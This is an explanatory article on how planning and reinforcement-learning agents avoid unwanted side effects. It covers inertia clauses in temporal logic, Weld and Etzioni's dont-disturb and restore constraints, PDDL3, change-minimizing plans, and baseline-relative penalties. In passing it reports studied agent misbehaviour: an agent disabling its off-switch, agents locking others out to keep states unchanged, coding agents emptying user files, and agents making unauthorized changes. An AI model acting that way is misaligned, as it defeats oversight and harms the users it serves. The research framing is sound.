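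If there is also a five-minute shortcut that requires dirtying a rug and leaving a gate open, it makes no difference with k = 1, because asking about only one of the two could not make the shortcut available. With k = 2, the robot should ask about both the rug and the gate. In the worst case, both are locked and the lift is free, and the regret is 18 minutes. If the robot left either one out of the question, it could miss the shortcut and lose 25 minutes.

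Comparing every possible question takes too long when there are many features. The paper's algorithm, MMRQ-k, starts with one question and finds the plan that produces its worst case. It adds the features that plan changes to a working set, then considers other questions about features in the set. It skips any question that would do no better against a worst case it has already found, and stops when it has no questions left to consider about those features.

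Zhang and colleagues tested the MMRQ-k algorithm in 1,500 randomly generated 6-by-6 grids with 10 carpets each, where the robot did not know which carpets it was allowed to dirty. Crossing a carpet usually carried a lower penalty than crossing bare floor, but every grid had a path that avoided carpets. MMRQ-k always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret and needed much less computation than checking every question about relevant features. A greedy method did nearly as well when k, the number of features per question, was small. The difference between the two methods was largest when k was four and there were ten relevant features to choose from.

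Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. If the user will almost certainly refuse the rug and the gate, asking about them is a waste. The paper also evaluated questions by their average regret, assuming a given probability that each feature is free. MMRQ-k still did better than the greedy method except at extreme probabilities.

This method improves on a safe plan the robot already has, but the courier may not have one if the building has no ramp. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses that case with a robot that asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

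One of the paper's examples, put in courier terms, has two routes that both need the lift, while one also needs the rug and the other the fire door. The user allows the lift with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6. Asking first about the feature most likely to be allowed takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about the lift takes only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. The paper's methods generalize this by favoring questions that help either to find an allowed route or to rule out every route. In grids with 10 to 14 carpets, they needed close to the minimum number of questions. Computing the best possible question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, and the paper's methods were much faster.

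*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) classes the methods in both papers as ways to constrain an agent's actions, and proposes learning from user feedback and altering the environment as complementary approaches. Asking questions lets the user answer before anything breaks. But both querying methods assume that the robot can predict what its actions will change and that the user understands the features it asks about. The robot also can't ask about or lock something that no feature describes, such as scratches on the floor.

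## Clauses that require things to stay as they were

Zhang and colleagues' robot must never change a locked feature. In a logical objective, an author can impose the same restriction with an inertia clause. For a fact p, three forms are useful:

- G(p ⇔ X p) requires p to have the same value at each step as at the next, so p never changes in either direction.
- p → G p, without a G in front, applies only to the first step. If p is true at the start, it must stay true. If p is false at the start, the clause requires nothing.
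- p → F G p also applies only to the first step. If p is true at the start, it must at some point become true for good. On a trace that ends, this means that p is true in the last state, whatever happened in between.

On finite traces, the first form needs a "weak" next operator, which counts as satisfied when there is no next state. In the usual semantics, X p is false in the last state because nothing follows it, so the clause would force p to be false there.

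Suppose the courier has to pass through a door, and let "closed" be true when the door is closed.

| What happens to the door | G(closed ⇔ X closed) | closed → G closed | closed → F G closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts closed, robot leaves it open | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Starts closed, robot closes it again | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |
| Starts open, robot leaves it open | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
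| Starts open, robot closes it | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |

If a closed door is the only way to the addressee, the first two forms make delivery impossible. The third lets the robot through as long as it closes the door afterward, but doesn't limit how long the door stays open. A robot could prop open the door of a cold store for an hour, then shut it, and still satisfy the clause. If somebody has opened the door to air the corridor, only the first form requires it to stay open. An author can make the other two cover this case by adding a second clause about "not closed".

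All three forms use the starting state as a guide to what people want. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) supports this by citing Shah and colleagues (2019), who observed that people have generally already arranged their environments to suit themselves, so a designer mainly has to specify which features a system should not disturb. But the starting state is sometimes not what people want. If a trolley is blocking the fire door when the courier sets out, G(clear ⇔ X clear) forbids the robot to move it.

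### dont-disturb and restore

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) built two such requirements into a planner. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one scenario, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves the steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, a software agent that has to bring disk utilization below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files that nobody had backed up to tape.

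The planner assumes that the initial state is completely known, that only its own actions change the world, and that those actions have fully predictable effects. Each action's description must also list every fact the action changes, because general axioms that would imply indirect effects are not allowed.

Let w₀ be the initial state, wⱼ the state after the j-th action, and wₙ the final state. C is a sentence that may contain variables, and Cθ is C with those variables replaced by particular objects.

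- A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ such that Cθ is true in w₀, Cθ is also true in every later state wⱼ.
- A plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ such that Cθ is true in w₀, either Cθ is true in wₙ or the goal logically implies that Cθ is false.

The first corresponds to p → G p and the second, apart from the exception for the goal, to p → F G p. Variables let one constraint cover many objects. For example, dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)) protects every file on the disk, because each must either have a copy on tape or still exist as a file.

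Neither constraint requires the agent to repair what was already wrong. If C is the condition that all of Gore's files are read-protected, and one of them is readable at the start, the agent may leave that file alone but may not expose any others. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent because each one protects only what is true in w₀. An agent that does nothing stays in w₀, so the empty plan satisfies them all. Ordinary constraints can contradict each other, as "G closed" and "G not closed" do, and no algorithm can always determine whether a set of first-order constraints is consistent. The goal may still conflict with a set of dont-disturb constraints, since the empty plan usually fails to achieve it.

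Weld and Etzioni say that dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P) is legal and forbids any change to P. Read literally, their definition makes that constraint forbid nothing, because a contradiction is never true in w₀. Two separate constraints, dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P), do forbid any change to P, and together they amount to G(p ⇔ X p).

### Safety before the goal, the goal before tidiness

Weld and Etzioni rank the three kinds of requirement. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the goal, because it covers conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them. If the only way to free disk space is to delete valuable files, the agent should refuse the request. The goal overrides a restore requirement, which covers tidying up, such as hanging up phones, closing drawers and recompressing files. If an order can't be carried out without leaving one file uncompressed, the user presumably still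 wants it carried out.

The formal definition of restore is stricter than this. It permits a mess only when the goal implies it, as "uncompress this file" implies that the file ends up uncompressed. The goal F delivered does not imply an open door. If the courier can deliver the parcel but cannot close the door behind it, leaving the door open violates the constraint under this definition. Their planner still behaves as they intended, because it drops any cleanup goal that it cannot achieve.

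Joining the clauses with "and" in a single LTL formula loses their ranking. Suppose one policy always delivers the parcel and closes the door 90% of the time, while another delivers 92% of the time and always closes the door. The satisfaction probabilities of F delivered ∧ (closed → F G closed) are 0.90 and 0.92, so the planner chooses the second policy, which makes eight fewer deliveries in 100. To keep the ranking, the planner would have to first rule out policies that violate the safety clauses, then maximize the chance of delivery among the rest, and only then consider the door.

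### Four responses to a threatened violation

The planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve its goals and subgoals. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would make the constraint false. For example, an effect that makes P false violates P ∨ Q only if Q is false too.

Suppose the planner is considering rm paper.tex, the command that deletes a paper. Afterward paper.tex is no longer a file, which violates the tape constraint if the paper has no copy on tape. The planner has four possible responses:

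| Response | When it works | For rm paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true in the initial state | Fails, because paper.tex existed |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can make false before the action | Fails, because the deletion is unconditional |
| Evade | The planner can make sure that the rest of the constraint holds after the action | Works if the agent first copies the paper to tape |
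| Refuse | Always | The planner leaves out this deletion and looks for another way to free space |

The courier could use the two responses that fail here. If the vase was already broken at the start, the planner can disavow the effect of driving into it. If driving past the vase breaks it only when the robot's arm is out, the planner can confront the threat by adding a step that folds the arm.

These checks take little computation. Comparing an action with e effects to a constraint with c literals (basic facts or their negations) takes time proportional to e × c. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, confronting takes time that depends on the size of the condition, and refusing takes constant time. Evading takes as long as working out what must be true beforehand for the action not to violate the constraint.

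The effect on the whole search is harder to estimate. Refusing an action leaves fewer options to explore, which may speed up planning, but the remaining safe plans may be much longer, and the planner may search forever. Confronting and evading can add subgoals. Weld and Etzioni still preferred constraints to a utility function over states, because finding the best plan may require examining every plan. Their agent accepts any plan that achieves the goal within the constraints.

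### Tidying up too late

The planner handles restore in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring restore constraints. It then posts a cleanup goal for each restore constraint that an action in the plan violates, and tries to extend the plan to achieve these goals. Cleanup actions can also violate restore constraints, so the planner checks them too. If wiping a counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, it can plan to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs as they fall.

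This procedure can fail even when a tidy plan exists. Suppose the courier robot can go through an ordinary door or one with a paper seal, and the planner picks the sealed door in the first phase. The robot can't mend a torn seal. The second phase only adds to the existing plan, so the planner abandons the cleanup goal, although the robot could have used the other door and closed it. Letting the planner revisit its first choice would solve this, but in the worst case it would have to search through every way of achieving the goal.

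Weld and Etzioni did not run into the problem in the cases they investigated, such as an agent that searches old mail files and then recompresses them. They offer two reasons. The first is that most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, partly because people have equipped these environments with tools such as undo commands and dishwashers. The second is a conjecture that a planner can usually achieve cleanup goals in any order without undoing earlier ones, so the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. Both reasons are plausible for compressed files, but the first does not apply to torn seals, because tearing a seal is not reversible.

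### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

*Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) later added similar requirements to PDDL, the standard language of the international planning competitions. Its constraints apply to the whole series of states a plan produces. In one example, a plan must bring a package to London and satisfy `(always (clean truck1))`. Unlike `dont-disturb`, `always` includes the initial state, so if truck1 starts dirty, no plan is valid.

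PDDL3 has no "next" operator. Gerevini and Long deliberately left it out, partly because in a plan with parallel actions, something happening elsewhere in the plan could produce the next state. G(p ⇔ X p) therefore has no direct translation, but an author who knows the initial state can write "always p" or "always not p" instead. A PDDL3 specification can also compromise on the courier's door by requiring "at most once not closed" and "closed" at the end, which lets the robot open the door for a single stretch of time.

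The language can reproduce Weld and Etzioni's ranking. If "always" constraints and the goal are both mandatory and they conflict, no plan is valid and the robot doesn't act. Tidiness can be a preference, which a plan may violate for a penalty. Gerevini and Long's examples include a preference for all trucks to end up clean and back where they started.

The penalty for violating a preference has to outweigh the extra steps needed to satisfy it. If closing the door takes two extra steps, and the penalty is 1 for each step and 1 for an open door, the plan with the lowest total penalty leaves the door open. An author who doesn't know how long plans might get can't be sure that any fixed penalty is high enough. Gerevini and Long solve this by minimizing v + (1 − 1/T), where v is 1 if the plan violates the preference and 0 otherwise, and T is the plan's total time. The second term is always below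 1, so a plan that closes the door beats one that leaves it open, however long it takes.

*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) allows these conditions in the domain description as well as in individual problems, for safety conditions or operating procedures that every valid plan must respect. This may be the most useful feature for dealing with omitted constraints. An office could write the clause about the vase once, in the domain description, and people who later assigned deliveries would not have to remember it.

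Researchers still use these operators. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) covers five of them, including "always". In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022), Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues study the simpler case of a condition that must stay false throughout a plan, such as "vase broken or side door open". Their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to that condition, so it can abandon them before it occurs. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than both discarding only the states where the condition already holds and translating the constraint into an ordinary planning problem.

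A counter can turn a requirement about the whole plan into one about its last state. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds to each state a count of the dangers the plan has triggered so far, and the goal requires this count to be zero at the end. A robot that opens a forbidden door and closes it again would pass a check of the door's final position but fail the check of the counter.

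### UNCHANGED in TLA+

TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for specifying computer systems, requires authors to state which variables stay the same in each step. As in the contract for enrolInCourse, i′ = i means that i keeps its value, and it can be abbreviated as UNCHANGED i. According to *Specifying Steps in TLA+*, almost all programmers and software engineers expect that deleting i′ = i would make no difference, because in a programming language a variable keeps its value until a statement changes it. In TLA+, the deletion allows i to take any value. For the example algorithm, TLC, the program that checks TLA+ specifications, would then report an error because one step would have infinitely many possible outcomes. Someone specifying the courier's task gets no such warning, because F delivered is a well-formed formula without a clause about the door.

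### Changes that a delivery needs

An inertia clause on "delivered" would contradict F delivered, so an author is unlikely to write one. It is easier to overlook changes that the goal needs but doesn't mention, such as the lift doors opening in the previous section. The restore form works for these changes if the robot can undo them.

A clause that requires things to stay as they were doesn't work for things that the task uses up. Weld and Etzioni's example is making an omelet, which requires breaking some eggs but not an unlimited number. They considered a "min-consume" constraint that would make the agent use as little of a resource as possible, but the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least. Whoever writes the specification could instead set a fixed limit, such as three eggs, if they know the right number in advance.

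### Changes that other people make

A formula applies to the trace, regardless of who caused the changes in it. Suppose a delivery takes 20 steps, and at each step there is a 2% chance that a colleague opens a storeroom door that the robot doesn't need. If the robot leaves the door alone, it satisfies the clause closed → G closed with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. It can raise this to nearly 1 by locking the storeroom first, so the clause gives it a reason to lock the colleague out, even though the clause was meant to prevent interference.

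In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues quote a warning from Amodei and colleagues that an agent penalized for any distance from the initial state will resist changes made by nature and by other agents. They note that this flaw is less visible in classical planning, which assumes that only the planning agent changes anything. Weld and Etzioni relied on that assumption, so they did not need to distinguish the agent's changes from other changes in their definitions.

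One repair is to add a proposition such as "robot_opened", which is true only when the robot itself opens the door, and forbid that instead. This works for direct actions but misses indirect effects. If the robot opens a window and a draft blows the door open, "robot_opened" stays false.

Weld and Etzioni suggested that the constraint name the agents whose changes it covers. With "self", the agent is responsible only for its own changes. With "Sam", it also cleans up after Sam and tries to stop Sam from violating safety constraints, and with "everyone" it does this for all agents. They saw serious problems with the wider versions. The agent does not know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might put away tools that somebody is still using. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent. They expected users to find such an agent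 extremely annoying.

### One clause for every proposition

An author might want to protect everything rather than choose what to protect. The restrictive default in the previous section left 17 of the courier's 20 propositions off its list, so writing it as a formula takes 17 clauses of the form G(p ⇔ X p). The formula is short, but its automaton may be large. A deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each combination of truth values that the 17 propositions can have in the first label, which makes 2¹⁷ = 131,072 states, plus one for the start and one for failure.

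The author can avoid this when the initial state is known. Each clause then becomes G p or G not p, and the automaton needs only two states, "unchanged so far" and "violated". A planner that builds the automaton only as needed also avoids building most of it, since any given start leads to just one of the 131,072 combinations. The size matters more for a learned policy that has to work from many starting states.

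Better translations help with temporal goals generally. *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) translates such goals using a parameterized automaton. On standard benchmarks, this approach consistently outperformed TLPlan, an earlier planner for temporal goals, often by orders of magnitude.

Even 17 clauses protect only what the vocabulary describes. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) lists this limit among the drawbacks of earlier methods for avoiding side effects. Klassen and colleagues point out that people usually design symbolic planning domains by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols to represent many side effects. They expect more general domains, perhaps learned from data, to describe far more of what an action changes, though these descriptions may contain errors.

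A larger vocabulary would let an author protect the floor from scratches, but it would also include facts that change during every delivery, such as the robot's battery level and tire wear. If each of these had an inertia clause, the robot could never leave its charging station. The author would have to remove clauses one at a time, or let the planner treat keeping each fact unchanged as a soft goal and penalize changes, as *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) does.

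## Choosing the plan that changes least

If the planner treats keeping facts unchanged as a preference, the author needs no list of exceptions for battery charge and tire wear. The robot may run its battery down when the delivery requires it, and will still avoid breaking the vase if another route exists. Klassen and colleagues defined this preference for classical planning, where actions have predictable effects and the goal describes the final state. A plan is change-minimizing if it achieves the goal and no other successful plan ends in a state closer to the initial one, as measured by a distance function d.

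Unlike an inertia clause, a preference for the plan that changes least can't make a task impossible, because if any plans achieve the goal, at least one of them changes the least. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* points out that in a large task nobody can tell in advance which facts could keep their initial values without making the goal unreachable.

The simplest distance is the number of fluent side effects, which are facts whose final value differs from their initial value although the goal did not require the change. A fluent-preserving plan has as few of these as possible. Suppose the courier's goal is that "delivered" is true in the final state. "Holding", "intact" and "closed" (for a door on the detour) start true, and "at_desk" starts false.

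| Plan | Facts changed besides "delivered" | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, vase broken | holding, at_desk, intact | 3 |
| Detour, door left open | holding, at_desk, closed | 3 |
| Detour, door closed again | holding, at_desk | 2 |
| Detour, door closed again, robot drives home | holding | 1 |

The last plan is fluent-preserving. The robot drives home even though nobody asked it to, because that restores one more fact. It doesn't matter how long the door stood open, because the count depends only on the first and last states.

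### Paying for each change at the end

Klassen and colleagues did not need a new planner for this. They rewrite the problem so that any planner that minimizes the total cost of its actions will find a fluent-preserving plan:

1. The planner chooses ordinary actions, which are all free, until the goal is true.
2. It executes a new action called `end`, which requires the goal to be true. No ordinary action is available afterward.
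3. For each fact that the goal does not mention, it executes one of two bookkeeping actions. One is free but requires the fact to have its initial value. The other costs 1 and requires the value to have changed.
4. The rewritten goal is complete once the planner has executed `end` and checked every such fact.

In the example, the bookkeeping total is 3 for the corridor plan and 1 for the best detour, and it always equals the number of fluent side effects. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the plans with the lowest total in the rewritten problem correspond to fluent-preserving plans for the original one.

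The checks can make the search much larger. With 20 propositions, one of them in the goal, there are 19 facts to check and about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders in which to check them. The implementation therefore fixes one order in advance.

### Goals that a plan blocks

Whether a change is bad often depends on whom it affects. If a robot finishes its job still holding the only screwdriver, that may be fine for the robot, but no one else can use the screwdriver. Klassen and colleagues therefore define two kinds of side effect in terms of what other agents can do afterward.

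- A plan has a *goal side effect* on an agent if the agent could have achieved some goal before the plan and cannot achieve it afterward.
- A plan has a *policy side effect* on an agent if a particular way of achieving a goal worked before the plan and does not work afterward.

When a goal becomes unreachable, every way of reaching it fails, so a goal side effect always comes with policy side effects. A policy side effect can also occur alone, in which case the agent can still reach its goal but has to find another way.

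One example is the Canadian wildlife domain, a grid in which a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct path, it blocks all three goals. But it can clean up to three cells, and if it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. The raccoon has to take a different path from the one it planned. This plan has one goal side effect, on the beaver that wants the wood, and two policy side effects.

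Given a weighted list of goals that other agents might have, a goal-preserving plan minimizes the total weight of the goals it blocks. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, the total is the probability that the plan blocks that agent's goal. A designer who wants to preserve freedom of choice could instead give weight to goals that people probably won't pursue.

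The rewritten problem includes every agent's actions so that the planner can find such a plan. Once the truck has reached the factory, an action called `clone` saves a copy of the state. For each goal on the list, the planner restores that copy and tries to reach the goal using only the relevant agent's actions. If it can't, it adds a penalty equal to the goal's weight. Another version of the rewriting handles policy side effects by checking whether the other agent's existing plan, or the last part of it, would still work.

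### Twelve planning problems

Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on 12 problems in four domains. One domain was the wildlife grid. The other three were adapted from planning competitions and involve aircraft carrying passengers, hoists storing crates, and robots painting floor tiles. The table gives results for three of the problems. The paper gives no count of changed facts for goal-preserving plans.

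| Problem | Type of plan | Facts changed | Goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | Standard | 17 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Wildlife | Fluent-preserving | 13 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Wildlife | Goal-preserving | – | 1 | 38.0 s |
| Floortile-a | Standard | 6 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Floortile-a | Fluent-preserving | 2 | 1 | 16.9 s |
| Floortile-a | Goal-preserving | – | 0 | 56.4 s |
| Storage-c | Standard | 14 | 2 | 0.4 s |
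| Storage-c | Fluent-preserving | 10 | 0 | 7.0 s |
| Storage-c | Goal-preserving | – | 0 | 16.2 s |

Two of the 12 problems are copies of storage-c with extra, irrelevant objects. In the other ten, standard plans blocked six goals altogether, fluent-preserving plans four, and goal-preserving plans one. Changing fewer facts helped a little, but protecting the goals directly helped much more. The numbers are small, and the researchers chose these domains because agents could get in each other's way.

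Standard planning took about half a second on every problem. Fluent-preserving planning took between 6.2 and 163.5 seconds and goal-preserving planning between 14.1 and 97.2, though most of the difference between those ranges comes from the copies of storage-c, and the goal-preserving runs used a different planner. Rewriting the problem took up to 50 seconds more. Fluent-preserving planning took 7.0 seconds on the smaller copy of storage-c and 163.5 on the larger, which has three times as many objects. It may also be slow in offices, which contain many objects unrelated to any given delivery.

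### Why the count does not measure harm

In floortile-a, the plan with fewer changes blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open. Robots in that domain cannot stand on painted tiles, so losing access to one tile can matter more than several other changes. In the wildlife problem, changing four fewer facts left no additional goals open. Every changed fact counts equally, so in the courier example a broken vase and an open door each add 1. An author can give the vase a higher weight, but only if they think of it in advance.

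The count also depends on how the designer represents the world. In an example from *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, a truck delivers two packages and either returns to its depot or stays where it made the last delivery. Staying adds two changes, because "truck at C" becomes false and "truck at A" becomes true. By this measure, parking a truck in the wrong place is twice as bad as breaking a vase represented by one fact. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point about a spinning fan, which may be constant or constantly changing depending on how the designer represents it.

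*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how this could matter for coding agents. A user asks for a script that appends one file to another without appending the same content again if it runs twice. The agent's script prevents the repetition by emptying the source file. It could instead have created a marker file to record the merge. If the model has one fact for "source file has content" and one for "marker exists", each solution changes one fact, but only emptying the source file destroys the user's data.

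Chen and colleagues pair each of their 150 tasks with a test for success and a test for one particular harm, rather than counting changes. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm. The tasks are ones that weaker agents had already completed while causing harm, so these figures do not measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the changes an agent makes with a list of those the user authorized. In 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, 11 language models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Most of the successful runs with unauthorized changes involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before changing anything. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The comparison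 measures whether the agent exceeded its permission, not whether it caused harm, so an unrequested comment on an internal ticket counts as a breach even if everyone finds it useful.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Counting changes from the initial state gives the agent a reason to resist changes made by others, as an inertia clause does. Amodei and colleagues warned about this flaw. It doesn't show up in classical planning, which assumes that nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the initial state is also the state that would exist if the agent did nothing. In a busy office, these two states soon differ, and a robot that minimizes the count would shut doors that its colleagues had opened, even if it had nothing to deliver.

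*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* turns this into a formal test for reinforcement learning agents. The test removes the task reward and keeps only the part meant to prevent side effects. If the agent can earn more of this remaining reward than it would by following a baseline policy, such as standing still, it has an interference incentive. The paper's basic method, which rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible, creates such an incentive for most distributions of future tasks.

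Researchers in reinforcement learning looked for a better state to compare with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward that grows with the distance between the current state and a baseline state. They compare three baselines:

| Baseline | Compare the current state with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
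| Starting state | The state when the agent started | The agent prevents changes by others |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The comparison misses delayed effects |

In their sushi restaurant example, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline, the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because that would be an irreversible change. With the inaction baseline, the agent leaves the dish alone, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the inaction baseline fails when the agent's job is to save a vase from falling off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After the agent takes the vase off the belt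 and collects its reward, it therefore puts the vase back on the belt, and the vase falls and breaks.

Logical objectives allow the same trick. F delivered requires "delivered" to hold at at least one step. If "delivered" is true only while the addressee has the parcel, the courier can hand the parcel over, take it back and drive home, which satisfies the formula and leaves no changes in the final state. Klassen and colleagues' planner would not do this, because its goal must be true at the end. An author who writes LTL and penalizes changes would need F G delivered, or a baseline that also penalizes the courier for taking the parcel back.

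The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed effects, the agent also predicts what would follow if it did nothing from then on. Putting a vase on a moving belt therefore incurs a penalty, even though the vase breaks later. "Doing nothing" still needs a sensible definition because, as Amodei and colleagues observed, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive.

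These researchers also replaced the count with measures of what the agent can still do. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* averages, over all states, how much harder each state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Unlike a simple check of whether the agent can get back to the baseline, it gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for action a in state s is, before scaling,

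Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ is doing nothing and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect from function i after that choice. The absolute value means that gains in ability also count. Otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve. Five random functions were enough to prevent side effects in one of their small test environments. But a version that compared only single steps still disabled its off-switch, because the shutdown it avoided would have come later.

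Both measures concern the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put something on a high shelf without limiting its own abilities, but shorter people can no longer reach it. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) instead reward the agent for the future rewards it expects others to receive. One variant penalizes only losses relative to the initial state, though an agent could still harm some people and offset that harm by undoing losses elsewhere.

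*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a robot's plan depends on the weight it gives each person. Alice loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers, and the robot loses 50 if it builds a fence. If the robot gives Alice no weight, it cuts through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around the garden but does not build a fence to keep Bob out. With a weight of 10, the damage Bob would do counts as 200, so the robot builds the fence and Bob has to take the long way.

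Baselines of this kind are still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise inaction baseline and penalizes only changes for the worse. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), research on side effects typically penalizes an agent for deviating from a baseline, often one where the agent takes no action.

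### How much to pay for less change

In Klassen and colleagues' rewritten problem, ordinary actions have zero cost, so the courier would drive around the whole city to avoid a single change. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* adds a penalty ω for each changed fact to the plan's ordinary cost. If the corridor route has a cost of 10 and the detour 14, and the vase is the only difference in the final state, the planner takes the detour only when ω is above 4. The task's author again has to choose how much a change matters without knowing which change the plan will make.

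The paper tests two ways of applying the charge. The *lazy* method checks all the facts at the end, much as Klassen and colleagues do. The *eager* method adds the charge to each action that moves a fact away from its initial value, which guides the planner during the search. Given half an hour for each of 1,847 standard planning tasks, an ordinary planner solved 948. The eager method solved between 863 and 893, depending on ω, and the lazy method solved only 123 to 138.

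The faster, eager method penalizes the robot for opening the courier's door and never removes the penalty, even if the robot closes the door again. The method can therefore make the robot choose a route without a door, but it gives the robot no incentive to close a door it has opened.

In the tasks the lazy method could solve, most of the lowest-cost plans already made as few changes as possible. Even with the highest penalty, only 37% of the method's plans made fewer changes than the ordinary plans. When a plan with fewer changes did exist, the reduction could be large. In one satellite task, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and made eight changes, while a plan with a cost of 12 made only three.

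Penalties can also make an agent less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favors for one another that may harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced the share of risky favors that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also lowered the share of favors that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same seven percentage points. When agents instead received automatic feedback about downstream errors, they could keep granting favors but choose safer ways to carry them out.

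### Later goals, other agents and missing facts

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is myopic, because it checks only what others can do immediately after the plan. Suppose the courier prints a label and leaves one sheet of paper in the printer. Either Alice or Bob could still print a page, so the plan blocks neither goal, but they can't both print one. The rewritten problem doesn't capture this conflict because it restores the saved state before each goal.

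The method also assumes that others wait until the robot has finished. If the courier takes the only trolley for the whole afternoon and returns it at the end, the plan has no side effects by any of the three definitions, even though nobody else could use the trolley. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent carries a tool for its entire shift. To address this, they give the agent a share of the reward that others receive while it works. This approach requires a good guess at what the others want and assumes they do not adapt their behavior.

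Like inertia clauses, the count covers only facts that the model describes. A list of other agents' goals is similarly limited to the goals someone included. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might cause more disruption to protect the goals on its list, and so block goals that nobody listed. In the wildlife domain, a truck that knows only about the beaver may use up all its cleaning on the way to the tree and the wood, leaving the raccoon cut off from the fountain.

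## Indirect effects and endless exceptions

A planner can protect a fact or count a change only if it can predict what each action will do. An action's description usually lists only some of its effects, called direct effects. The only direct effect of flipping a light switch is the switch's new position. If the switch is part of a circuit, flipping it may also turn off a lamp. This indirect effect follows from the direct effect and a domain law, which is a general statement of how facts in the environment depend on each other. The ramification problem is the difficulty of accounting for indirect effects.

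*Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) describes a long chain of effects in which a lamp goes out, somebody walks into a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm.

An author could try to write every indirect effect into the action's description. Thielscher considers a switch that is part of n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. If each entry in the description gives the complete outcome for one arrangement of the switches, describing a flip of the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ entries, or 2,048 for ten circuits. A new domain law could force the author to rewrite all of them. Stating each law once and having software work out the consequences is much easier, but the software then needs a way to determine which consequences to draw.

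### A suitcase with two latches

In 1995, Fangzhen Lin described a suitcase with a spring that opens it whenever both latches are up. The domain law is

open ⇔ (up1 and up2).

Suppose a domain law says that a case is open whenever both its latches are up. Latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up, and the case is closed. If someone raises latch 1 and nothing else changes, both latches will be up while the case is still closed. That would violate the law, so something else has to change.

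| Outcome | Latch 1 | Latch 2 | Case | Facts changed | Fits the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | Up | Up | Closed | 1 | No |
| The case opens | Up | Up | Open | 2 | Yes |
| Latch 2 drops | Up | Down | Closed | 2 | Yes |

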